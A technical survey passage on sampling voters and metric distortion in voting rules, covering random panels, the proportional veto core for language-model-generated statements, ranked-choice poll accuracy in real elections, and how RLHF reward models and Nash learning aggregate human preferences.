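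Caragiannis, Micha and Peters mainly study panels that choose the candidate with the lowest total distance from their own members, as a citizens' assembly might do after discussion. Such a panel also needs about ln(m/ε)/ε² members, but the expected total distance from all voters to its chosen candidate is only 1 + ε times the lowest possible. The factor of 3 therefore comes from using rankings instead of distances, and sampling adds only the ε. With ten candidates and ε = 0.1, their proof requires 11,970 members.

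### Exact shares again

Exact pairwise shares do not determine the plurality winner, and neither do exact shares for sets of three. They can still guarantee a good candidate. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) collects the lowest distortions that rules can achieve if they may choose the winner partly by chance:

| Information about the population | Lowest possible distortion |
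|---|---|
| Who wins each head-to-head contest | 4 |
| Exact shares for every pair | 3 |
| Exact shares for every set of three | 7/3 |
| Complete rankings | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved the bounds of 7/3 and 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. For sets of three, they choose each candidate's probability of winning so that, for every candidate c, if we draw two candidates with these probabilities, a random voter prefers c to both at most a third of the time. To check this, we only need to know what share of voters like each candidate best within each set of three.

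A pollster can also find a nearly best winner with few exact queries. The knockout tournament described earlier finds a Condorcet winner, if there is one, with m − 1 pair queries. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if there is none, the tournament winner's total distance from the voters is at most on the order of log m times that of the best candidate. With fewer than m − 1 queries, no method can guarantee any finite ratio.

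### Two favourites and a referee

A pollster who accepts a larger ratio needs only a handful of voters, and on average even one is enough. Electing the favourite of one random voter gives an expected total distance between the voters and the winner of at most three times the minimum, for any number of voters and candidates. A single draw can do much worse, however. Suppose 999 of 1,000 voters are at candidate a's position and one is at candidate b's. With probability one in 1,000, b wins, and the total distance is 999 times what it would be if a had won.

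*Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2018) therefore studies squared distortion, the worst-case expected value of the squared ratio. In this example the expected squared ratio is 999. In the paper's mechanism, Random Referee, two random voters each name their favourite candidate, and a third chooses between the two. Candidate b then wins only if at least two of the three draws pick the one voter at b. This happens about three times in a million, so the expected squared ratio falls to about 4.

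They prove that squared distortion is never above 21. A voter at distance Z from the best candidate o has a favourite within 2Z of o. If both proposers are close to o, so are both proposals. If the referee and one proposer are close to o, the other proposal can win only by being at least as close to the referee. Let U and V be the proposers' distances from o, and W the referee's. The winner is then within 2α of o, where α is the smaller of

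max(U, V) and W + min(U, V)

If μ is the cost of o, the winner's cost is at most μ + 2α, so its expected square is at most μ² + 4μE[α] + 4E[α²]. U, V and W are independent, and each has mean μ. Since α ≤ U + V, the middle term is at most 8μ². Since α² is at most the product of the two bounds on α, and so at most UW + VW + UV, the last term is at most 12μ². The expected square of the winner's cost is therefore at most 21μ².

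This implies a distortion of at most √21, or about 4.58. This is weaker than the bound of 3 for a single random voter, but it comes with a much lower limit on the risk of a very bad winner. The chance that the winner's social cost is more than 100 times the lowest possible is at most 0.21 per cent, compared with 3 per cent from the single-voter bound.

The referee's comparison is necessary when there are many candidates, although a majority among three first choices would work just as well in the two-candidate example. Suppose 1,000 voters name 1,000 different favourites. Any method that uses only these answers must give some candidate at least a one in 1,000 chance of winning. That candidate and its one supporter could be far from all the other voters and candidates, who are close together. The expected squared ratio is then close to 1,000 again. Fain, Goel and colleagues prove that for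 any method that uses only voters' top k choices, with k fixed, squared distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates, even if every voter answers. A referee avoids this because nearly every voter would reject the distant candidate.

More voters reduce the risk further. In *Concentration of Distortion*, Fain, Fan and Munagala (2020) study a method in which 2k − 1 random voters name their favourites and then choose among them by Copeland's rule. For any c of at least 17, the probability that the winner's total distance from all voters is more than c times the smallest possible is at most (17/c)ᵏ. With nine sampled voters, the chance of a ratio above 100 is at most 0.014 per cent, however many voters and candidates there are. They also simulated the method with ballots from a 2015 vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where 23 projects gave more than eight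 million possible budgets. A few extra sampled voters made the outcomes much less variable.

### A few comparisons from every voter

Such small samples work only because the voters are chosen at random. Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026) prove in *Tree Plurality Veto* that, even with two candidates, any deterministic method with distortion at most α needs on the order of n/α bits of information from n voters. A deterministic method can still keep each voter's task short.

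*Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* (Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, 2024) studies methods that choose up to t comparisons for each voter to make. It is motivated by platforms such as Polis and by the training of AI models on human feedback, where t is much smaller than the number of candidates m. The best possible distortion then grows like m/t.

It cannot be lower, as an example with 100 candidates and five comparisons per voter shows. The n voters make 5n comparisons, which mention 10n candidates counting repeats, so some candidate is compared by at most n/10 voters. The other voters, at least 90 per cent of the total, may all like this candidate best or all like it least. Whatever the method decides, the candidate it chooses may have 19 times the cost of the best one.

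Their algorithm achieves a distortion of order m/t without returning to any voter. It uses a form of Plurality Veto, a rule that Kizilkaya and Kempe introduced in 2022. The first half of the voters each give a point to their favourite. The others take turns removing a point from their least favourite candidate who still has points, until one point is left. Finding a favourite or least favourite among six candidates takes at most five comparisons. The algorithm therefore starts with six candidates, keeps the winner, adds five more, and continues with new voters for 20 rounds.

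The order of m/t depends on choosing comparisons in the light of earlier answers. This table leaves out constant factors and logarithmic terms:

| The next comparison may depend on | Best distortion | 100 candidates, 5 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | m/t | 20 |
| Only other voters' answers | m/t | 20 |
| Only the same voter's answers | m²/t² | 400 |
| No answers | m²/t | 2,000 |

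Asking voters to name their favourite among all the candidates helps far more than asking for extra comparisons. Chen and colleagues start with this question and group voters who give the same answer. They then merge the groups in rounds. In each round, the voters in the merging groups rank only those groups' winners, and Plurality Veto picks one of them. Suppose voters name 10,000 different favourites and each merger joins ten groups. Four rounds produce a winner, and since each round adds at most 2 to the distortion, the final distortion is at most 9. Ranking ten candidates four times takes about 100 comparisons per voter. Without the question about favourites, no method using 100 comparisons per voter can guarantee a distortion below 99.

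### When the alternatives are unlimited

Nobody can list all the statements that a group might adopt as its common position, but language models can now write any number of them. One AI system, the Habermas machine, drafts statements for a group and selects one with Schulze's rule, under which a narrow majority can override everyone else. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different standard, which extends the proportional veto core that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every minority a veto in proportion to its size. If 30 per cent of voters all prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to some statement, they can block it.

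Percentages of an infinite set need a definition, so Chooi and colleagues use a probability distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model for a fixed prompt. A group T of the n voters blocks statement a if there is a set S of statements that all its members prefer to a, and

probability of S > 1 − |T|/n + ε

The ε-proportional veto core is the set of statements that no group can block. A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε for which it belongs to the core, so a lower value means more common ground. In the 100-voter example, with equal weight on the three candidates, the critical ε is 0 for b, 0.07 for c and 0.27 for a.

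With ε = 0, the core of an infinite set of statements can be empty. Suppose statements 1, 2, 3, … have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, …, and all voters prefer higher numbers. Everyone then blocks every statement in favour of the next. For any positive ε, however, the statements in the core have a total probability of at least ε. If the n voters take turns striking out their least favourite remaining statements, and each voter removes a total probability of (1 − ε)/n, the statements left have a total probability of ε and all belong to the core.

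The sampling algorithm works similarly. It draws statements at random. A random voter then removes their least favourite, another random voter removes their least favourite of the rest, and so on until one is left. On the order of log(1/(εδ))/ε² statements and as many voters are enough for the remaining statement to be in the core with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the explicit formula gives 10,777 statements and 10,776 voters.

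For each drawn statement outside the core, the proof considers only one group T that can block it and one set S that the group prefers, because a sample could not represent every possible group of voters. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all the chosen groups and sets probably have nearly their true shares in the sample. Their sampled counterparts can then still block these statements, and the removal procedure never ends with a statement that a group in the sample can block.

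The matching lower bound again comes from the difficulty of telling two coins apart. Suppose half the voters prefer statement a and half prefer b. If the distribution draws statement a with probability slightly above ½ + ε, only a is in the core, and if it draws b with that probability, only b is. Distinguishing the two cases takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² random statements. A similar example with two electorates shows that as many answers from voters are necessary. Yet 30 random statements include a member of the 0.1-core with 95 per cent probability, and the rest of the sample serves to identify it.

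Voters may find it hard to pick the worst of thousands of statements. They can compare statements in pairs instead, but the procedure then takes about 58 million comparisons in this example, or about 5,400 per voter. Chooi and colleagues prove that finding a member of the core for n voters and m statements takes at least on the order of nm comparisons in the worst case.

The veto core also gives a bound on metric distortion. Suppose the distribution over candidates is that of a random voter's favourite. Hall's theorem on matchings then implies that a candidate is in the ε-core exactly when we can pair at least a share 1 − ε of the voters in the way described earlier. Such a candidate's total distance from the voters is at most 4/(1 − ε) − 1 times the smallest total for any candidate. The sampling algorithm becomes Plurality Veto with random voters, each of whom answers one question. If 10,777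 name a favourite and 10,776 cast a veto, the ratio is at most 3.44 with 95 per cent probability. The sample size does not depend on the number of candidates, m, so combining the two results removes m from the bound of Anagnostides and colleagues for a distortion of 3 + ε.

### An experiment with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on six political topics. For each election, a language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each of them and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The rules received the rankings of only 20 random voters over 20 random statements. These are the mean critical ε values for the statements chosen on abortion, measured against all 100 voters and statements:

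| Method | Mean critical ε |
|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 |
| Borda | 0.0075 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 |
| STV | 0.0203 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 |

Veto by consumption, which finds a member of the core among the sampled voters and statements, did best on all six topics. Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. A language model that wrote its own compromise after seeing the 20 statements and rankings scored 0.0030 on abortion. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, its score worsened to 0.198, while the score for veto by consumption stayed at 0.0013.

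The small samples worked much better than the worst-case bound suggests. But the test favours veto by consumption, because it measures the property this rule is designed to achieve. Even random statements had a mean critical ε of at most 0.061 in the mixed electorates, so most statements came close to the core. The same model wrote the statements and simulated the voters, whose rankings may be more predictable than those of real people.

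### Can a good ratio hide a bad choice?

With a distortion of 3, the chosen library site can be 3 km from voters on average when another site is only 1 km away on average. Some voters can also be very far from the winner even when the average distance is low. A nearly best candidate who loses is no use to a pollster who must predict the official result.

Much of the first problem is unavoidable with rankings alone, since counting every ranking has the same worst case. But the ratio for a particular election is often much lower. Anagnostides and colleagues computed it for the Eurovision Song Contests from 2004 to 2008. Depending on the year, the winning country's total distance from the voters was at most 1.18 to 1.41 times the lowest possible, under any distances that fit the votes.

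Cai and colleagues argue that the guarantee is valuable because it holds for every set of distances that fits the rankings, so nobody has to assume a particular map of voters and candidates. They also cite a result that a rule with distortion D for average distance has distortion at most D + 2 for many other measures, including the distance between the winner and the farthest voter.

The guarantee depends on costs behaving like distances. Shah contrasts this with a model in which each voter divides one unit of utility among the candidates in any way that fits their ranking. The best distortion a deterministic rule can achieve then grows like m², and rules that do well in one model can do poorly in the other. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah designed rules that are close to optimal in both.

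A random panel may, by bad luck, consist almost entirely of an extreme minority. If the organisers know how similar the voters are to one another, they can reduce this risk by drawing members from separate clusters of similar people. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters prove that with one such method, if a panel of at least three members picks the candidate that is best for the panel, that candidate's cost is always at most 127 times the lowest possible. With uniform selection, the cost under the worst panel can be a multiple of the lowest possible that grows in proportion to the population.

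## What simulations and real elections show

In theory, a sample can predict an STV election badly even if it contains almost every ballot. Iceland and colleagues give an example with four candidates, in which ties go against the candidate whose letter comes later in the alphabet:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d | a | c | b |
| 2 | a | d | c | b |
| 2 | c | d | b | a |
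| 2 | b | d | c | a |

In the full count, d loses the four-way tie for last place, c is eliminated next, and a wins the final tie against b. If one ballot that ranks d first is left out, b wins. If the missing ballot ranks another candidate first, that candidate is eliminated first instead of d, and d gains votes with each elimination and wins. So no sample of seven ballots elects a. With 1,000 voters in each group, no sample of 3,999 of the 4,000 ballots elects a either.

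In simulated and real elections, accuracy generally rises with the size of the sample, but in the worst case smaller samples do better. With m candidates, the STV winner always has at least 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ of first-place votes, so a single random ballot ranks the winner first with at least that probability, which is 12.5 per cent for four candidates. For a sample of half the electorate, there are profiles where the prediction is right at most 1/m! of the time, which is 4.2 per cent for four candidates.

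### Simulated electorates

Iceland and colleagues used several models to generate elections with 100 voters and five candidates, 100 elections per model. They drew 100 samples of each size from every election, applied STV and eight other rules to the samples, and counted how often each rule picked the STV winner of the whole election. The table gives some of the results in per cent. A random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time.

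| Model | STV, 5 ballots | Borda, 5 ballots | STV, 50 ballots | Borda, 50 ballots | Plurality Veto, 50 ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows, φ = 0.5 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Mallows, φ = 0.75 | 44.2 | 46.7 | 82.3 | 79.6 | 88.0 |
| Candidates on a line | 55.4 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 3.8 |
| Points in a cube | 47.6 | 56.4 | 77.8 | 74.8 | 23.2 |
| Candidates on a circle | 27.9 | 27.7 | 49.5 | 44.1 | 19.0 |

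In the line and circle models, a voter likes a candidate less the farther that candidate is from the voter's favourite. In the cube model, voters and candidates are random points, and voters rank the candidates by distance.

With five ballots, Borda predicts the STV winner better than STV does in three of the five models. Its lead is about ten points when the candidates are on a line. Micha and Shah found that Borda, which uses every place on the ballot, has a similar advantage in predicting plurality results. With 50 ballots, Borda keeps its advantage only in the line model.

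The results for Plurality Veto, in which voters take turns removing points from their least favourite candidates, look wrong. With only five ballots, it scored 97.5 per cent in the first Mallows model. Suppose a forecaster knew the whole central order except which of the top two candidates was the favourite. Each ballot ranks those two correctly with probability two thirds and gives no other information about their order, so the forecaster could identify the favourite from five ballots only 79 per cent of the time. The favourite nearly always wins these elections, so no rule that treats all candidates alike can score 97.5 per cent with five ballots.

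With 50 ballots, Plurality Veto does extremely well in the Mallows models. It is close to random guessing in the cube and on the circle, and on the line it does far worse. The high scores are probably an artefact, because a program that nearly always returned the first candidate on its list would produce this pattern if that candidate was the favourite in the Mallows elections and stood at the end of the line.

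### 275 real elections

The real data in the same study come from 275 elections, including city council elections in Berkeley and Glasgow, Alaska House of Representatives elections and internal elections of the American Psychological Association. Each election had 2 to 15 candidates and 143 to 39,401 votes. For each one, Iceland and colleagues drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes, starting at 5 per cent of the ballots.

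On average, STV was one of the best predictors of its own winner, even from 5 per cent of the ballots, but it was clearly the best only in Glasgow. Copeland and maximin were also among the best, while Plurality Veto was usually poor. Iceland and colleagues show these accuracies in graphs and give no overall percentage of correct predictions.

Iceland and colleagues also tried to use the simulations to improve the forecasts. For each sample, they found the model whose elections most resembled it and relied on the rules that had worked well there. One version added up the votes of all nine rules, weighted by their accuracy, and did almost as well as STV. Another picked one rule at random, with weights learned from the simulations, and did poorly on small samples because it often chose Plurality Veto. The researchers conclude that similarity to a model is little help in identifying which rule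 will predict well. If the Plurality Veto scores are an artefact, however, the second version's poor results are weak evidence for that conclusion.

A 5 per cent sample is 7 ballots in the smallest of these elections and 1,970 in the largest. The proofs on full ballots show that in a large electorate, the number of ballots sampled matters much more than the share, so a pollster can't use averages over elections of such different sizes to decide how many people to ask.

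### How a fair poll can favour the wrong candidate

Evan Rosenman and Jason Liang use fixed numbers of voters in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*. One of their examples is the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives. About 190,000 people voted, and the candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, both Republicans. Peltola had about 40 per cent of first choices, Palin 31 and Begich 28. Begich was therefore eliminated first, and Peltola beat Palin in the last round by about 3 points.

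Begich was the Condorcet winner, so the result depended on who came last in the first round:

| Last in first choices | Contest that follows | Winner among all voters |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | Peltola against Palin | Peltola, by about 3 points |
| Palin | Peltola against Begich | Begich, by more than 5 points |
| Peltola | Palin against Begich | Begich |

Rosenman and Liang drew 500,000 random polls of each size, from 10 to 1,000 voters, from the file of all ballots and applied STV to each poll. Every voter had the same chance of selection, so the only errors came from sampling. Begich was the most frequent winner in polls of fewer than about 50 voters. In samples this small, the 3-point gap between Palin and Begich often disappears or reverses, and Begich usually wins once either of the other two candidates is eliminated.

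This cannot happen in a plurality election between two candidates. The candidate ahead in the population is more likely to lead a random poll of any size, apart from ties.

Larger polls identify the winner more often, but not as often as the final margin suggests. If Peltola and Palin had been the only candidates, with the same 3-point gap, about 83 per cent of polls of 1,000 voters would have shown Peltola ahead. In the actual election, a poll identifies the right winner only if it also shows Palin ahead of Begich in first choices. By the normal approximation, about 73 per cent of polls of 1,000 voters meet both conditions.

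### When a larger poll helps a losing candidate

Palin won about 25 per cent of polls with 10 or 20 voters, but about 28 per cent of polls with 150 or 200. Her chance rose because she did best when Begich came last. She lost head to head to both rivals, but only narrowly to Peltola.

By the normal approximation, Begich comes last in about 48 per cent of polls of 20 voters and about 70 per cent of polls of 200. When he does, Palin beats Peltola nearly half the time in polls of 20 and about 40 per cent of the time in polls of 200. Palin's chance of winning therefore rises at first, because she faces Peltola more often and this outweighs her lower chance of beating her. In still larger polls, Begich nearly always comes last and Peltola nearly always beats Palin, so Palin's chance of winning falls towards zero.

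Combining two polls that agree on a winner can also produce a different winner. Under STV, a candidate can win two sets of ballots but lose when they are counted together, which is known as the reinforcement paradox. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) tested how easily this arises by redrawing the ballots of 416 real three-candidate elections 1,000 times each. In many of the elections without a majority winner, at least one redrawn set of ballots allowed the paradox.

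### Reporting chances instead of a winner

Pollsters usually run STV on their respondents' rankings, announce the winner and give one margin of error for the whole poll. Rosenman and Liang found that this margin is of little use for judging the result. In random polls of 1,000 voters, it was larger than 92 per cent of the gaps that decided eliminations in Alaska and 84 per cent of those in New York's 2021 mayoral primary.

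Estimating all the relevant gaps at once does not solve the problem. There are five gaps with three candidates and 49 with five. Rosenman and Liang computed joint 95 per cent confidence regions for the five gaps in Alaska. Even with 1,400 voters, almost 97 per cent of these regions were compatible with a win for any of the three candidates.

Their method estimates each candidate's chance of winning directly:

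1. Count how many respondents gave each possible ranking. With three candidates there are 15, including partial ones.
2. Add one imaginary ballot to each count. This is the prior distribution, which represents what the pollster assumes before seeing the answers.
3. Draw several hundred possible electorates from the distribution of ranking shares that results from these counts.
4. Run STV on each electorate and report how often each candidate wins.

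New York needs an extra step because its ballot allowed 173,485 possible rankings and the last poll by the firm Data for Progress had only 1,354 respondents. One imaginary ballot for each ranking would outnumber the real responses by 128 to 1. Rosenman and Liang therefore resampled the poll's responses many times to see which candidates consistently made the last three. Eric Adams, Kathryn Garcia and Maya Wiley were the last three in 99.7 per cent of the resampled polls, so Rosenman and Liang removed everyone else from the rankings.

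In the original poll, Garcia and Wiley were tied for second place with 31 per cent each. Adams would have beaten Wiley by 54 to 46, but would have lost to Garcia by 48 to 52. From this poll, the new method gives Adams a 56.4 per cent chance of winning, Garcia 42.8 per cent and Wiley 0.8 per cent. Adams went on to beat Garcia by 0.8 points.

Rosenman and Liang estimated from one particular poll that Adams had a 56.4 per cent chance of winning. As a check, they drew 25,000 polls of the same size from the actual ballots, and Adams won 68 per cent of them. They describe this as reasonably close to their estimate, but it measures how often a fair poll would name Adams, not how likely Adams was to win given one poll's results. A proper test would check whether candidates given a 70 per cent chance win about 70 per cent of the time, which takes many more than two elections.

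The choice of prior also matters. If one candidate's supporters rank nobody else, that candidate appears first in only one kind of ballot, so the prior gives them fewer imaginary votes than a rival whose supporters rank several names. Rosenman and Liang suggest limiting the imaginary ballots to at most 15 per cent of the sample.

### Sampled ballots with fewer choices

A survey could also make the task easier by asking for only the first few choices. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, shortened the ballots in 1,171 real elections with no first-round majority and checked whether the STV winner changed. Most were Scottish council elections for several seats, which the researchers recounted as if each filled only one.

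| Choices kept | Same winner as with full-length ballots |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 99.7% |

*Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2022) found that shorter ballots could have changed the winner in a quarter of 168 real elections. This effect looks much larger because the measure counts an election if any shorter length changes the winner. By a similar measure, the winner depended on ballot length in 26 per cent of the elections that Dickerson and colleagues studied. In most of these, the winner changed only when ballots were limited to one choice, which turns STV into plurality.

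Dickerson and colleagues then combined shorter ballots with sampling. They made 1,000 new elections from each original election, each by drawing 1,001 ballots with replacement, or fewer if fewer people had voted. For each new election, they counted how many different candidates won as the permitted ballot length changed.

One of the closest contests was the 2014 election for the District 8 city council seat in Berkeley, California. Lori Droste had 1,318 first choices, George Beier 1,198, Mike Cohen 1,165 and Jacquelyn McCormick 837. After McCormick and then Cohen were eliminated, Droste beat Beier by 2,072 votes to 2,056. In the real election, Droste won at every ballot length. Of the 1,000 samples, 614 had the same winner at every length, 383 had two different winners depending on the length, and 3 had three.

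In 308 of the 1,171 elections, every sample had a single winner across all lengths. The most winners in any one sample was two in 546 elections, three in 297, and four in 20. These are maximums over each election's 1,000 samples, and only 62 of the more than one million samples with at least five candidates had four winners.

These counts measure how much ballot length matters within a sample, not how often the sample finds the true winner. A sample that elects Beier at every length counts as stable, even though it picks the wrong winner. Such mistakes must be common in Berkeley, because Droste's expected lead over Beier in 1,001 ballots is under four votes, with a standard deviation of about 30. Droste would therefore be ahead in only about 55 per cent of samples. Raising this to 95 per cent would take about 197,000 draws with replacement, more than 40 times the number of votes cast.

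In a race this close, how partial ballots are treated can matter as much as the sampling. About 390 Berkeley voters ranked neither finalist. Iceland and colleagues filled in missing choices like these by copying from voters with the same first choices, or at random if there were no such voters. They report a margin of victory of 0.022 per cent for the completed ballots, or about one ballot. In the official count, nine voters would have had to switch from Droste to Beier to change the winner.

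### Which narrow eliminations matter

Many close eliminations have no effect on who wins. In the 2022 election for Alaska's State Senate District E, Roselynn Cacy was eliminated with 5,518 first choices, only 14 fewer than Roger Holland. Cathy Giessel had 5,652. Kapoor and Staecker (2024) explain in *Ahead of the Count* that Cacy was a Democrat and the other two were Republicans whose supporters mostly ranked the other Republican next, so Cacy would have lost clearly to either of them. When they simulated a recount, Giessel's chance of winning was 100 per cent.

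New York's primary was similar in its early rounds. In random polls of 1,354 voters, the order in which the weakest candidates were eliminated varied widely. This order made no difference, because Andrew Yang, who finished fourth, was well ahead of all of them and well behind the top three. Every simulated poll of more than 400 voters identified the last three candidates correctly. It was harder to tell whether Garcia or Wiley would face Adams and who would then win.

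Heitzmann (2026) observes in *STV Audit Graphs* that strong candidates in real elections tend to start strong and stay strong. In the constructed examples, the winner is often close to elimination in every round. This difference helps to explain why real elections need far fewer ballots than the general bounds for STV, which allow for a decisive gap in any set of remaining candidates.

The Alaska House race was hard to call from a sample, even by the standards of real elections, because the margin of victory was about 1.5 per cent of voters. By the normal approximation, about 3,500 random ballots would be enough to identify Peltola as the winner with 95 per cent probability. The general bound for all voting rules gives about 33,000, and Dey's bound for STV gives more than 800,000, over four times the turnout. Even 3,500 is more than the sample size of any of the 14 New York polls that Rosenman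 and Liang reviewed, which had between 416 and 3,012 respondents.

Post-election audits also benefit because many eliminations don't matter. A risk-limiting audit draws paper ballots at random until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until it has counted them all. With four candidates, 18 of the 24 possible elimination orders lead to a different winner, and the audit must rule out all 18. Ek, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections*, test these orders with bets like those described for e-values, and can often reject many orders at once. For example, if more ballots rank x first than rank y above x, y can never overtake x, which rules out every order that eliminates x before y.

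*RAIRE* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2019) reports that a small fraction of the ballots is enough to audit almost all the real STV elections with available data, provided the original count contained no errors. In the first trial of such an audit, for San Francisco's 2019 district attorney election, 200 ballots were enough to confirm the result among postal votes (*You can do RLAs for IRV*, 2020). But auditors have an easier task than pollsters, because they start with a reported winner and can draw from all the ballots cast.

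### People who do not answer

The studies that redraw ballots from real elections all leave out a major problem with actual polls, which is that voters may refuse to answer, change their minds before election day, or tell the pollster one ranking and cast another. *Survey Statistics* (2026), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, makes this point about Rosenman and Liang's work, noting that sampling is only one of many sources of error in a poll.

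Rosenman and Liang tested one small departure from ideal conditions. They weighted their simulated polls by region using turnout in the 2020 presidential election, which differed slightly from turnout in the elections they studied. Larger polls still tended to give the true winner a higher chance. But they sampled voters at random within each region, so the test does not cover polls in which one candidate's supporters are less willing to answer.

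Partial counts on election night give some idea of the effect of non-random sampling. Kapoor and Staecker replayed Alaska's 2022 US Senate election by adding precincts in random order, so neighbours' votes arrived together. Lisa Murkowski won the election, but in two of three additional replays the early votes pointed to a strong result for Kelly Tshibaka.

A modest difference in response rates could have changed the winner in a poll of the Alaska House race. Suppose Palin's supporters had been one eighth less likely than other voters to take part. Palin would then have had about 28 per cent of first choices in the poll, and Begich about 29. Palin would have been eliminated first, and Begich would have beaten Peltola even if all the missing Palin supporters preferred him to Peltola. A larger poll with the same bias would have increased confidence in a Begich win.

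## Human preference data for training AI models

A company that trains a chatbot on human preferences runs a kind of survey. The candidates are the answers the model could give to a prompt, and there are far too many for anyone to rank. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many people therefore each compare a few pairs of answers, picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. The datasets usually don't record who made which choice, so two choices by one person can't be distinguished from choices by two different people. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) estimate that each voter provides about one bit of information.

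Developers then fit a reward model to the choices and train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards. The usual reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each answer x a reward r(x) and predicts that x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If x's reward is 1 higher than y's, the predicted probability is 73 per cent. Since each answer has only one reward, the model treats all disagreement between people as random variation around shared preferences.

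### Rewards in the order of Borda scores

Suppose both answers in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, in which answer y has probability μ(y). The rewards that best fit a large dataset then reproduce every answer's overall success rate:

Σ μ(y) P(x beats y) = Σ μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y))

Both sums run over all answers y, and comparing x with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the chance that x beats a random rival, which is a Borda score that gives common rivals more weight. The right side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every answer, so an answer with a higher score has a higher reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the case where all pairs count equally, which gives the ordinary Borda order.

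RLHF can therefore pass over an answer that most people like best. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers in the order a, b, c, another 30 per cent rank them b, c, a, and 10 per cent rank them c, b, a. Answer a is the first choice of 60 per cent and the Condorcet winner. But b gets 130 Borda points per hundred people and a gets 120, so b has the highest reward. If c makes up less than a quarter of the draws, a has the highest reward instead, although nobody's preferences have changed.

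The link to Borda breaks when an answer's rivals depend on which answer it is. Here is an example with four answers:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One third | c, a, b, d |
| One third | a, b, d, c |
| One third | d, c, a, b |

Suppose everyone prefers a to b, but almost all the comparisons are between b and d, d and c, or c and a. In each of these pairs, the answer named first wins two thirds of the time, so the model makes its reward about 0.69 higher than the other's. These three differences add up, so b gets the highest reward of all, 2.08 above a's. Independent draws could not produce this result, because a's Borda score is higher than b's for any μ.

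The problem could affect leaderboards too. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and warn that the ranking is sensitive to how models are selected for comparison.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

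Nash learning from human feedback searches for a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers, that no other policy beats more than half the time. It does not use rewards. The policy is an equilibrium strategy of a game in which two players each pick an answer, and the first player's payoff is the margin by which people prefer that player's answer. Voting theorists call this strategy a maximal lottery.

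Nash learning gives all the probability to the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it picks a in the example with three answers. If there is none, the policy is usually a mixture. In the Minneapolis election with no Condorcet winner, Arab beat Gordon by 2.7 points, Gordon beat Worlobah by 1.0, and Worlobah beat Arab by 0.2. With three candidates in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so Worlobah would get 69 per cent, Arab 25 and Gordon 6. Worlobah does well because only Gordon beats Worlobah, and Gordon loses clearly to Arab.

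Both methods use only pairwise shares. More annotators make these shares more accurate, but even exact shares do not always determine the plurality or STV winner.

### What comparisons hide about strength of feeling

Gölz and colleagues ask whether these methods at least lead to answers that people like on average. In their model, each user's utility for an answer is between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means more consistent choices. If users have a 1 per cent chance of picking their worst answer over their best, β is about 4.6. Distortion here is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces.

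Some distortion is unavoidable, because a comparison gives little information about how much someone cares. Suppose β = 4.6, there are many answers, and 18.7 per cent of users have utility 1 for answer a and 0 for the rest. The other users have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for everything else. The first group chooses answer a in 99 per cent of its comparisons with other answers, and the second group, which is nearly indifferent, does so in 38.7 per cent. Overall, a wins half its comparisons, as does every other answer. If each user makes one comparison, nobody can tell which answer is a, even though its average utility is 0.187 and that of every other answer is 0.081.

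If the second group's utilities are even smaller, and the first group shrinks to match, the ratio approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ)

This distortion is 2.34 for β = 4.6 and about β/2 when β is large. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a lower distortion for every number of answers. With more comparisons per user, the limit still applies to any method that, when one of the m answers loses to every other, picks that answer with probability at most 1/m. A more sophisticated method might detect that the same few users keep choosing answer a.

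Nash learning attains this limit, and the proof is short. Let U(x) be the average utility of x, and let ℓ be the average slope of σ between 0 and β. The steepest slope of σ is ¼. Gölz and colleagues show that

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ β(¼U(x) − ℓU(y))

and the same holds for policies. No policy beats the Nash policy more than half the time, so with the Nash policy as x and the best policy as y, the left side is at least 0. The best policy's utility is then at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals the limit above.

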